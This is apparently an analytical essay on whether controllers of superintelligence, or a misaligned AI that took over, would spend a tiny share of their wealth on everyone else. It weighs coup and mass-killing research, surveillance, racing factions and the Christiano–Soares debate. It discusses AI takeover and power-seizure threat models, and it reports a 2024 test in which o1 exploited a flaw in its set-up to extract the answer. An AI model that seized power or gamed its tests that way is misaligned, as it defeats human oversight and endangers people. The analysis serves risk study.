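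But some controllers might want servants who can't leave. Even a well-paid butler can resign if he has a good income elsewhere, and a ruler who enjoys being obeyed may dislike that. The earlier replies don't address this desire. Being vastly richer than other people doesn't make them obey, and neither does competing with other controllers. Admiration won't satisfy the ruler either if the pleasure comes from making people do what they would rather not do.

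A ruler like this could still give outsiders lavish lives, but only if they obeyed. Outsiders would have the material comfort predicted by the cheap-kindness argument, but no security or say in how they lived. It is unclear how many people would want to rule this way, because the surveys asked about income and leisure, and players in the money-burning games could not give each other orders.

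## When well-off outsiders look dangerous

A controller who doesn't care about rank may still withhold the gift out of fear. People who are healthy, educated and well supplied can organise more easily than people who spend their days looking for food, and some of them will want the controllers gone. So the gift uses up resources and may also raise the chance that outsiders overthrow the controllers.

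### What a small risk costs

Let x be the share of their resources that the controllers spend on the gift, and p the amount by which the gift raises their chance of losing everything. For controllers who value resources in proportion to the amount, the expected loss is about x + p. Giving everyone 100 kilowatts would take about two trillionths of the Sun's output. If it raised the chance of a successful revolt by one in a million, the expected loss from that risk would be a millionth of everything the controllers have, about half a million times the share spent on energy. Growth shrinks x but doesn't change p, so for rich enough controllers nearly all of the expected loss comes from the added danger.

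A one-in-a-million risk could still matter to the controllers, even though people accept roughly that chance of dying when they drive a few hundred kilometres to visit a friend. The controllers have a great deal to lose, and slight altruists by definition don't want the gift very much.

The model with logarithms shows how much risk they would take. If outsiders become ten times richer, a controller whose concern for them has weight a gains a log 10. A controller who is R times richer than an outsider, and who falls to an outsider's standard of living after a revolt, loses (1 − a) log R. The gift is worth the risk if

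p < a log 10 / ((1 − a) log R).

The table takes R to be 80 billion, the lead that each of ten controllers would have after thousandfold growth.

| Weight on outsiders (a) | Highest one-off risk the controller would accept | Highest added risk in one year, with 1,000 years of rule at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 11 million |
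| 0.0001% | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 11 billion |

The last column is stricter because one year of kindness has to make up for the chance of losing a thousand years of rule. A controller with a 1% concern for outsiders would readily take a one-off risk of one in a million, but the same risk every year would be close to the limit. A controller who expected a revolt to end in prison or execution would accept less risk than the table suggests. Nobody could measure risks this small, so a nervous controller and a calm one might make different decisions about the same outsiders.

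### Before control is complete

During a seizure of power, and for some time afterwards, the danger to the controllers would be much larger than one in a million. Tom Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century. Few of them were in mature democracies, but he thinks AI could create new weaknesses in those countries' armed forces. He also says that the head of an AI project who secretly diverted 1% of its computing power could have the equivalent of a million clever, hard-working people plotting for them.

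How many people would die depends on how the group takes over. 80,000 Hours' article on power concentration notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the heads of an AI company slant the advice their systems give to government and become strong enough to dictate terms to other countries without using force. But a group that built its own army would have to defeat or frighten the existing ones, and a rival with nuclear weapons might attack rather than submit to it permanently.

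Slight altruism would do little to restrain anyone at this stage. Suppose that crippling a rival group would raise a faction's chance of winning from 90% to 91%. If the prize is a lead of 80 billion to one, a controller with a 1% concern for outsiders values that percentage point about eleven times as much as making everyone else ten times richer. The model leaves out the harm to the victims, which even a slight altruist would give some weight. But sparing them would lower the faction's chance of winning, and slight altruism only motivates help that requires almost no sacrifice.

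If the struggle killed 1% of humanity, about 83 million people would die before the gift began.

### Why governments have killed civilians

Past struggles for power give good reason to worry about this period. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, found that governments intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of the uprisings with the most far-reaching aims, such as overthrowing the government. The risk varied a lot with the kind of resistance. Hoeffler's (2016) review of the statistical research, *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, reports that about 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 happened during civil wars.

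Much of this killing was a response to a threat. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000 and concluded that mass killing is often a calculated strategy against guerrillas. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and rely on local people for food and shelter, so governments attack those people. Mass killing was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime. Valentino's *Final Solutions*, a book on twentieth-century mass killing, argues that the impetus usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, often without active support from the rest of society.

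A case in Sri Lanka fits this account closely. By the middle of 1989, Marxist rebels were close to military victory and had refused to negotiate. The democratic government gave the army a free hand, and death squads killed young people throughout the poor rural areas where the rebels had most of their support. Between 13,000 and 30,000 people had died by the time the killing stopped in January 1990, when the rebel leadership was gone and its supporters were too frightened to act.

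That case comes from Harff (2003), *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, which examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or the mass murder of political opponents began during 35 of them. Harff counted 37 such campaigns after 1955, and all but one started during or just after a civil war or regime collapse. The exception was Syria in 1981, where the government was facing a smaller rebellion.

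Harff then looked for features that separated the 35 cases from the rest. Autocracy multiplied the odds of mass killing by 3.5, a previous genocide by 3.4, and an ideology that justified persecuting some category of people by about 2.6. The other three factors were extensive earlier upheaval, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and little foreign trade. She estimated that a country in crisis with none of the six had a 2.8% chance of mass killing, and one with all six had a 90% chance.

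A faction that had just seized a country by force would probably have at least three of these features: autocratic rule, a major upheaval behind it and, if machines made everything it needed, little reason to trade. Harff's model gives that combination a 30% chance of mass killing, with a range of 16% to 50%. This estimate is rough because the model misclassified about a quarter of the cases it was built from, and nobody in those cases had advanced AI.

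### Rulers who need not fear a revolt

Once the controllers have won, superintelligent policing might bring p close to zero. If most killing is a response to threats, it should then stop. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* partly supports this, since it found that before the 1990s atrocities mostly ended when the perpetrators had achieved their goals by overwhelming force. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about censorship and torture, but thinks secure rulers might still use them out of spite or fanaticism.

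Better information would also remove one reason for killing indiscriminately. Armies massacre villages partly because they can't tell which villagers are helping the enemy. A system that could identify every plotter would let the controllers stop a revolt by arresting a few people or blocking their messages.

But the same technology would remove several things that have restrained rulers. According to Hoeffler, armed groups that depend on civilians for food, money and recruits are less likely to commit atrocities, while groups funded by foreign governments or natural resources are often more likely to. However, one study she reviews found that rebels who lived off gemstones or drugs were no more violent towards civilians. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) built a model in which mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of income and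 labour is unproductive, and data on countries and ethnic groups supported it. Full automation would push both conditions to an extreme, because outsiders' labour would be worth almost nothing. In their model, though, the risk also rises when institutions constrain how rulers share out the income, and controllers under no such constraint could keep everything without killing anyone.

People have also been reluctant to do the killing. Hoeffler describes research on Bosnia and Rwanda which found that leaders had trouble getting regular soldiers to kill civilians, so they recruited thugs, sometimes by releasing criminals from prison. In Rwanda, about 10% of the killers were responsible for 83% of the deaths. Obedient robots would not refuse to kill, and they would not change sides as the Romanian army did in December 1989.

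Fear doesn't explain every mass killing. Harff notes that the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, targeted the Cham, a Muslim minority that posed no obvious threat to it. An ideology like the Khmer Rouge's may give rulers a reason to kill even when they are safe. Much of the killing by China's communist government also came after it had won the civil war, though it still imagined that it had many enemies. The Khmer Rouge lost power only because Vietnam invaded, and nobody could invade a faction that controlled the whole world.

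How the group takes power matters for this reason too. In Harff's data, countries where a government had carried out one genocide were more likely to have another, perhaps because leaders and security forces get used to responding to threats by killing. Controllers who won by persuading people would start without that habit and with fewer enemies who wanted revenge.

Even if the group policed outsiders perfectly, its members might still fear one another. One member might offer outsiders weapons or a share of power in return for help against the others. Wealthy outsiders would then look dangerous even if they could do little on their own.

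The evidence from frightened rulers therefore only partly applies. It is a good guide to the struggle for control and to the years when the controllers are still insecure. It probably overstates how many people secure rulers would kill for their own safety, and it is little help in predicting how they would treat a group they hated.

### Comfortable and confined

Controllers can be both generous and safe by giving outsiders comfort and withholding whatever looks dangerous. Weapons are the obvious thing to withhold, and most people live happily without them.

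Controllers would next be wary of letting outsiders own capital. If outsiders owned a millionth of the world's machines and doubled them every year, then after twenty years they would own about as many as the controllers do now. Cautious controllers would therefore rather pay outsiders a yearly allowance than give them a stake in the machines. The allowance would be worse for outsiders because the controllers could stop it at any time.

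Outsiders would probably not get the most advanced AI either, since anyone who had it could use it to design weapons or plan a revolt. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, ordinary citizens use limited consumer versions while people close to the ruling council use the best systems. A limited version could still be an excellent doctor, teacher or architect. Outsiders would also have to rely on it for most of what they knew about the controllers.

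Fear could also limit how much the controllers give outsiders. A person using a megawatt would use roughly half the energy of the Hiroshima bomb each year. Most of that might be used for flying, but controllers who worried about sabotage might prefer to limit outsiders to 100 kilowatts each. Scott Alexander's terraformed moon in another galaxy would be even harder to allow. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so the controllers would have to send police with the owner.

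Surveillance would be the easiest restriction for controllers to impose. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people, not counting informants. Using a one-kilowatt machine for each outsider to watch them all day would add 1% to the energy needed to give each of them 100 kilowatts. Controllers with a faint worry about revolt would be as willing to use energy on surveillance as those with a faint concern for others would be to use it on the gift, and the same person could easily feel both.

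Governments that fear revolt have also limited movement. World Peace Foundation's *From the Colonial War Handbooks* describes the British campaign against guerrillas in Malaya, where in 1951 officials imposed strict food controls and forced villagers to move. They resettled about half a million people, many behind barbed wire, and later gave some of the new villages schools, clinics and clean water. Some residents ended up with better services than before, but they could not leave when they liked.

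Births are a less obvious target. Scarce resources would be a poor reason to limit them in the near future. If the population grew by 1% a year for a thousand years, it would become about 21,000 times larger, and giving everybody 100 kilowatts would still take less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. The same growth would require the Sun's entire output after about 2,700 years, and people who stayed on Earth would reach the limit on waste heat much sooner. Controllers who expected to rule for ever might therefore start limiting births early, and controllers who feared revolt might simply want fewer outsiders. Birth limits can coexist with growing prosperity, as in China, which limited most couples' births for more than three decades while its living standards rose enormously. Limiting the births of one group is graver. The United Nations Genocide Convention, which Harff quotes, counts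 measures to prevent births within a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as genocide if the aim is to destroy the group, even if its members live in luxury.

An outsider under all these restrictions could have a beautiful house, superb medical care and a very long life, which would satisfy the conclusion of the cheap-kindness argument, but they would be neither secure nor free. The controllers' fear of outsiders is therefore a weaker objection to the argument than it first appears, because controllers can deal with most of that fear by taking away outsiders' freedom without reducing their comfort.

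### When generosity is the safer choice

The added risk, p, is the danger from well-off outsiders minus the danger from poor ones, so it can be negative. Prosperity gives people better means to revolt but less reason to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poor outsiders have a 50% chance of revolting and a one-in-a-million chance of winning if they do, while well-off outsiders have a 5% chance of revolting and a five-in-a-million chance of winning. The danger to the controllers is then half as great if everyone is well off. A gift of food, housing and medicine, without capital or weapons, should lower the danger further, because it removes reasons to revolt without adding much to people's power.

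Rulers have often understood this. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance, partly to draw workers away from the socialists, whose organisations he had banned. The Saudi king increased spending during the uprisings of 2011 for a similar reason. 80,000 Hours says one reason governments now have to keep people happy and healthy is that it makes rebellion less likely. But it argues that automation would remove the main reasons, which are that healthy people work better and pay more tax.

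Cruelty may also fail to keep order. Military Strategy Magazine quotes a theorist of guerrilla warfare who thought nothing was more self-defeating than punishing civilians collectively. Many people who study rebellions agree, but Downes points out in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* that some governments have defeated insurgents by using violence against civilians indiscriminately. His case is the Boer War, in which Britain burned farms and held families in camps, where about 28,000 Boer civilians, most of them children, and many thousands of black Africans died. Kindness often keeps the peace better, but a ruler with enough force can sometimes manage without it.

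The argument also depends on outsiders being able to cause trouble. As policing improves, a ruler who keeps people comfortable so that they stay quiet has less reason to continue, and outsiders would again depend on the controllers' concern for them.

While the controllers are still insecure, buying peace could do a lot of good, but it would not reach everyone. Output would have grown only a little by then, so the controllers would spend where trouble was most likely. Soldiers, engineers and people living near the capital would probably do well, while a subsistence farmer in Malawi, who threatens nobody, would probably get nothing.

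## Other things the controllers could want the resources for

Controllers who feel safe and don't care about rank might still have another use for the resources they would give to everyone else. Most people couldn't find uses for all of the Sun's energy, so they wouldn't miss two trillionths of it. But someone with a scope-sensitive goal would always have a use for more, because the last trillionth does as much for the goal as the first.

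### A gift that stops growing

Suppose a controller spends c on such a goal, and their satisfaction is

c + b log w₁ + b log w₂ + …

with one term for what each outsider has to spend. Another dollar on the goal always adds 1. Another dollar for an outsider who has w adds b / w, which falls as the outsider gets richer and reaches 1 when w equals b. A controller who can afford it therefore raises every outsider to b and puts everything else into the goal.

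Growth then shrinks the gift as a share of output but doesn't make the gift any larger. If b is ten times today's average income, everyone lives lavishly once output has grown enough to provide it. If b is $3 a day, outsiders live on $3 a day however large the economy becomes. Growth doesn't help them meet the rule a ≥ L / G, because this controller's a shrinks as fast as G grows, so all that matters is whether b is at least L.

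Most people probably fall somewhere between this controller and the one who gives a fixed share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people who want some things in limited amounts and others without limit would, once very rich, have only the unlimited wants left to satisfy. A controller with both kinds of want might have the satisfaction

log c + c / M + a × (the average of log w over all outsiders).

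When c is well below M, the controller's own comforts matter most, and the gift is a fraction a of what they spend on themselves. When c is well above M, the unlimited goal matters most, and the total gift levels off at a × M. The formula for the gift is a × cM / (c + M). The table shows the income the gift would provide if a is 1%, with M measured in multiples of today's world output.

| Output, as a multiple of today's | No unlimited goal | M = 1,000 | M = 10 |
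|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | today's average | 0.9 times | 0.09 times |
| 1,000 | 10 times | 5 times | 0.1 times |
| 1 million | 10,000 times | 10 times | 0.1 times |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion times | 10 times | 0.1 times |

M could be much lower than 10. If a controller who already spent $1 billion a year on comforts cared more about some other goal than about further comforts, the gift would level off at $10 million a year, or about a tenth of a cent for each outsider. This controller would have the same 1% concern for others as the one in the second column. In 2021 Elon Musk answered Bernie Sanders's criticism of his wealth by saying that he was accumulating resources to help make life multiplanetary. That goal could always use more resources, because there are always more planets to settle.

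Low giving today is also a worse sign about a fixed-amount giver than about a fixed-share giver, who may only start giving later. A fixed-amount giver would start with the poorest, so if they could easily help somebody living on $3 a day and don't, their b must be below $3 a day.

### Which wants have no limit

Even a very long life would take relatively few resources. If controllers could store the Sun's fuel and burn it slowly, it would supply one person with a megawatt for about four million trillion trillion years, long after the other stars had gone out. A controller who thought that a life twice as long was twice as good would still want more fuel. But giving up two trillionths of the fuel would be like losing about five thousandths of a second from an 80-year life. It is hard to imagine anyone who cared at all about outsiders refusing for that reason.

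A controller could more easily want unlimited computing power, because they might use it to enlarge their own mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider whether a mind's capacity for welfare might grow faster than the resources needed to run it. If it did, concentrating resources in a few giant minds would produce the most total welfare. A controller who believed this could take everything for themselves and think they were doing good.

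Religious and political projects vary more in how many resources they could use. A cathedral on Mars would need a limited amount, but a controller who wanted as many worshippers as possible could always use more. Political leaders have sometimes let people die for a project when saving them would have taken a small share of what the state had. The Soviet government exported about 1.8 million tonnes of grain from the 1932 harvest, partly to pay for foreign machinery, while several million people starved. That was roughly 3% of the harvest, and it could have fed about five million people for a year. The Soviet Union was poor and in debt, so 3% mattered more to it than a trillionth would to controllers of a superintelligence, but the example shows that a ruler with a grand plan may give very little to people who are in its way.

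Filling the universe with happy minds is a more awkward goal for the cheap-kindness argument, because it comes from altruism. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom used estimates that computers around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. On these figures, one star could run 10²⁵ minds like ours on about 40 watts each. The 100 kilowatts that would give one outsider a lavish life could instead run about 2,600 happy digital minds, and giving every outsider that much power would mean about 20 trillion fewer happy minds.

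A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would find it hard to justify leaving resources to people. Shulman and Bostrom give many reasons why digital minds could get far more welfare from the same resources than people do. They might need fewer resources to sustain, run faster, or enjoy their lives more intensely. On a simple utilitarian view, everyone ought to hand all resources to such minds and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful, though Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this.

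The same reasoning can arise without considering digital minds. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we now want. He argues that the improvement from today's world to that utopia might be very small compared with the further improvement to the best future we could achieve. A controller who agreed might think the comfort of outsiders too small a benefit to bother with, even though providing it would take very few resources. MacAskill himself says that caring about good outcomes doesn't commit anyone to maximising them by every possible means.

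So altruism among the controllers is less reassuring than it sounds. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with scope-sensitive goals as among people in general. But altruistic controllers might care mainly about the trillions of minds they could create, in which case the people already alive would be competing with those minds for energy.

### Giving each side most of what it wants

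Few people are pure utilitarians, and anyone with doubts could act on them while giving up very little. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that benefit much more from it, or giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On a total utilitarian view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because the total would be so large. If the total were only the Sun's output, 0.01% would give each person about 4.6 trillion watts, around a quarter of the power that all of humanity uses now.

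This is a very good deal for both sides if they make it before either knows who will win. Shulman and Bostrom recommend accepting a lower chance of either extreme in return for a higher chance of the split. But a utilitarian who has already won gains nothing by keeping the deal, since 99.99% is less than 100%. Outsiders would then depend on the controllers having committed themselves beforehand or doubting their own moral views.

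How much a doubt should matter depends on how the controller compares the two views. Suppose they are 99% sure of utilitarianism and 1% sure of an ordinary human view on which the split, compared with giving outsiders nothing, secures 90% of everything that matters. If they treat the two views' stakes as equal, the split has an expected loss of about 0.01% and an expected gain of 0.9%, so the split is clearly better. If they count the stakes in lives, the utilitarian view's stakes are so much larger that it can outweigh the other even if the controller thinks it is probably false. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to that result, but they find it more plausible that such a person should set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

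### The price of sparing Earth

Outsiders also need somewhere to live, and they already live on Earth. Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass, but it has about half the rock in the four inner planets, and the controllers' factories would already be there. If the controllers were in a hurry to build, Earth would be the obvious place to start, so sparing it could delay them as well as leave them with less material.

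Delay would matter to the controllers because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still reachable in principle and that we lose about three of them each year. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of it, and waiting 50 million years would lose 1%. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This implies a compatible estimate, that each year of delay loses less than one part in a billion.

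Nearly all that the controllers would lose by sparing Earth is time. By Ord's figures, about 200 million billion watts of sunlight reach Earth, while all the stars in the reachable universe together give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. One second of delay loses a share of the reachable universe about a trillion times larger than Earth's share of that starlight.

Suppose that leaving Earth alone forced the controllers to build their industry on Mercury and the asteroids, so that their spacecraft left a year late. The proportional loss would be like losing half a second from an 80-year life. Ord's earlier book, *The Precipice* (2020), argues that the relative loss is what matters. A controller who agreed would need very little concern for outsiders to accept the delay. A controller who counted lives would see a much larger loss, because on Bostrom's figures the three galaxies lost, at a hundred billion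 stars each, could hold 3 × 10³⁶ minds at a time, compared with 8.3 billion people on Earth.

Even controllers who cared about the number of lives would have good reasons not to rush. Ord points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made their spacecraft faster, or the whole project more likely to succeed, by more than one part in 5 billion. Careful controllers would probably spend many years on tests, and leaving Earth alone during that time wouldn't delay them. The first spacecraft also wouldn't need a whole planet's material. Sparing Earth might cause a delay only if a shortage of rock from Earth was holding up the launch.

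They could also build comfortable habitats in space, move everyone there and dismantle Earth. The outsiders might live as lavishly as before, but most would presumably be heartbroken to lose the planet, and the sums above don't include that loss.

### When factions race each other

These losses may not be so small if someone else is trying to reach the same galaxies. If two factions have equally fast spacecraft and whichever arrives first keeps what it finds, a faction that spends a year sparing Earth would arrive a year late everywhere. It could lose everything, instead of one part in 5 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse include races to grab resources in space among the problems that rapid technological progress could bring. Such a race would be dangerous for outsiders even if neither faction wished them any harm.

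Competition could also reduce generosity more gradually, because generous factions would grow more slowly. If two equal factions could each double their output every year by reinvesting all of it, one that spent 1% of its output on outsiders every year would grow 1.99-fold instead. The gap would widen each year, but growth has a limit. Going from humanity's present energy use to using all the starlight in the reachable universe would take only about 110 doublings, and by then the generous faction would still have about 58% of its rival's output. A faction that gave a fixed amount would lose hardly anything after the first few years.

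That makes gradual competition less of a threat to small acts of generosity than it seems, at least if the factions leave each other alone. If they might fight, a small lead could decide who wins, and each would have a reason to match its rival's cuts. Forethought warns that evolutionary forces could produce a future that nobody chose, even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. A slight concern for outsiders would be one of the easiest things to lose in that process.

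An agreement between the factions could prevent most of this. If both spent 1% on outsiders, neither would fall behind, and if they divided the galaxies in advance, a year's delay would again lose only one part in 5 billion. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may both do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. If two equal factions fought a war that destroyed a fifth of all resources, each could expect to end up with 40% of the original total, compared with 50% if they split everything peacefully. Even if they owned only the solar system, the gift to outsiders would take about a hundred-billionth of the resources saved by avoiding war.

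Such a deal would work only if each side could check that the other was keeping it, and if no group outside it could overtake them. They would also have to make it early, since a faction that was certain to win wouldn't need to compromise. Forethought expects that superintelligence could enable iron-clad contracts, so that factions wouldn't have to trust each other.

Outsiders have nothing to offer in these negotiations, so one of the factions has to bargain for them. A single faction that cared about them might be enough. Forethought imagines a society in which one group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and a utilitarian group takes the other 20 billion or so galaxies. The utilitarians would give up almost nothing. This works because the two groups want different things. Factions that wanted to fill the universe with worship of different gods would have much less to trade,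 though they could still divide the galaxies instead of fighting over them.

Bargaining could also put outsiders at risk, because a faction's rivals could threaten to mistreat the outsiders it cares about. Forethought gives the example of someone who doesn't care about animals threatening to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. A rival might carry out its threat if the other side refused to hand over resources, so outsiders could suffer at the hands of people who had no particular wish to hurt them. An agreement would have to rule out threats as well as war, and Forethought isn't sure that every side would accept a legal system that did this, or that it would last.

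### When the number of minds grows

Generosity could also fail if there were too many recipients. A digital mind can copy itself much faster than people can have children. Shulman and Bostrom discuss what would happen to a universal basic income if digital minds had as good a claim to it as humans. If everyone received the same amount, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live on. If the payments went where they did the most good, nearly all the money would go to digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

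Even a huge gift could quickly become too small to live on if the number of recipients kept growing. Suppose the controllers promised 1% of the Sun's output, in equal shares, to every mind outside their group. If one digital mind and its copies doubled in number every month, and there were enough machines to run them, each share would fall to 100 kilowatts after about five and a half years. Ten months later it would be 100 watts, about what a resting human body gives off as heat. Every human who depended on a share would be starving, even though the controllers had kept their promise.

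Promising a fixed amount per head wouldn't solve this, because the total would grow with the population until the controllers stopped providing it. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding the problem would take some combination of favouring humans over digital minds, even those with an equal or better claim, and limiting how fast digital minds can reproduce. But they ask whether favouring humans would be like racial supremacy, and note that limits on reproduction would violate reproductive freedom if applied to humans.

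Controllers willing to discriminate could reserve a block of resources for the people alive at the start and their descendants. Even if that population grew by 1% a year, 0.01% of the Sun's output would give each person at least 100 kilowatts for nearly 1,800 years.

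## The same argument for a misaligned AI that might spare humanity

If a misaligned AI took power from everyone, including the company that built it, all of humanity would be in the outsiders' position. The cheap-kindness argument seems to apply here too, since an immensely rich AI that cared slightly about people would keep them comfortable unless its other goals weighed against helping them. Most writers who discuss this case ask only whether anyone would survive, which is a more modest hope than a terraformed moon for everybody.

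### Why an AI might care a little

In a 2023 reply to Nate Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a misaligned AI might be slightly kind. By this he meant that it might care about whatever weak beings happen to exist, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a big sacrifice. He measured kindness by the share of its resources that a mind would spend on getting those beings what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend far more than a millionth, and he took Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Since humans are our only example of a smart mind, Christiano found it odd to be so sure that AIs would be a million times less kind.

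A millionth is a low bar. Rich countries give 0.26% of their income in foreign aid, which is 2,600 times higher, although it goes to other humans. Our treatment of animals is a closer comparison and a less encouraging one, since people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Christiano answers that people kill cows for a substantial benefit and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small one. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, adds that farm animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something useful from them. A superintelligence would have no use for human labour or meat, so it would have no reason to run anything like a factory farm.

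Christiano gives several reasons to expect some kindness in an AI. A mind that uses a trillionth of its resources to help others is hardly any less successful than one that uses none, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove the habit. Companies also train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to behave kindly towards users. Humans evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone deliberately making them so.

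He also thinks messy minds have more chances to be kind. Suppose an AI has a thousand separate drives, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of including some concern for weak beings. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If that drive governed a thousandth of the AI's resources, it would control a billion times as much as a trillionth of them. As with the ten human controllers, this argument works only if the drives are independent. If the same training process left the same gap in all of them, a thousand drives would be no more likely than one to include that concern.

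Yudkowsky, as Christiano summarises him, thinks human kindness came from accidents of our history. Our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to them or owed them something, and used empathy to predict one another. An AI has a different history, so Yudkowsky thinks there is almost no chance it would be kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. He argues that if ten different things each made humans a bit kinder, kindness evidently isn't hard to produce, and another kind of mind would probably have its own causes of kindness.

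Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were still not very intelligent. If it had kept optimising those motives as humans became cleverer, it might eventually have removed their kindness, because a clever enough creature can work out when kindness is useful and doesn't need to be kind in general. Companies, by contrast, keep training AI systems as they get smarter. Christiano replies that this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training. He agrees that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability.

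He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, though he didn't think indifference accounted for most of that risk. People could also die in the fighting. Several AIs might each care a little about people and still fail to agree on sparing anyone. An AI might be so impatient that even a short delay mattered a great deal to it, or keeping people alive might take more resources than expected. An AI might also have something like spite.

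### What the AI would be caring about

Soares concedes that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, there is a decent chance that people alive now would have an enjoyable future. He objects to the assumption that the AI would satisfy them in precisely the right way. He introduced the word "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" brings in too many human assumptions about what it means to help somebody.

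An AI might grant wishes, for instance, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves with theirs. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Satisfying what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, and what they would want after long reflection are three different goals. Soares expects an AI clever enough to take over to understand all three, but understanding which one we would choose gives it no reason to choose the same one.

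He also doubts that humans are pseudokind. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it friendship before granting its wishes. So even a giver with no hostility can end up spending nothing on what others want, because the giver often sees a slightly different and better use for the same money. He wasn't sure he would put the chance that people end up dead, or as good as dead, above 90%.

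Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Another might govern everyone by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Another might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They compare these cases to human conservationists, who want to preserve nature but would probably edit out the parasites that eat other animals alive if they could. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the same site, they argue that it would also be horrible if an AI valued people as historical relics.

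This objection is stronger against the hope of lavish lives than against the hope of survival. Many of the ways an AI could distort human wishes would leave people alive in a world they hated, and only a few would kill them. Soares nevertheless guesses that the range of things an AI could care about is so wide that in practice people would simply end up dead. Christiano and others think respect for the wishes of existing beings is a fairly natural idea, which a mind could pick up without absorbing every human value. The debate has not got much further than asking whether that idea is natural for a mind trained on human writing.

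Human controllers could fail in the same way, though less badly, because they would know from experience why someone might want to keep their children. Canada's government and churches took about 150,000 Indigenous children into residential schools, many of them far from their families, to make them more like other Canadians. Many of the people who ran the schools thought they were helping the children. A ruler with a faith or a theory might well spend a millionth of their wealth on trying to improve outsiders who had asked only for food and a house.

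### Why an AI would not simply leave the sunlight

Yudkowsky used the comparison with Bernard Arnault to argue against the hope that the solar system is big enough for an indifferent AI to leave Earth its sunlight. He adds that if the AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts, a fraction of the light that falls on Earth alone, would power everyone's body.

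Plenty of people stop working once they have enough, and an AI might likewise want only some of the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and they get them by rewarding persistence. In a 2024 security test, the server that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's set-up, used it to start a new copy of the server, and had that copy print out the answer. Yudkowsky thinks training on harder and harder problems produces more of this behavior. Even an AI that wanted to do little work might build a tireless one to do it.

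Others hope that people could get their sunlight by trading for it. They base this on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky imagines two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 26 hours to make them all, and Sylvania, which is worse at making both, needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

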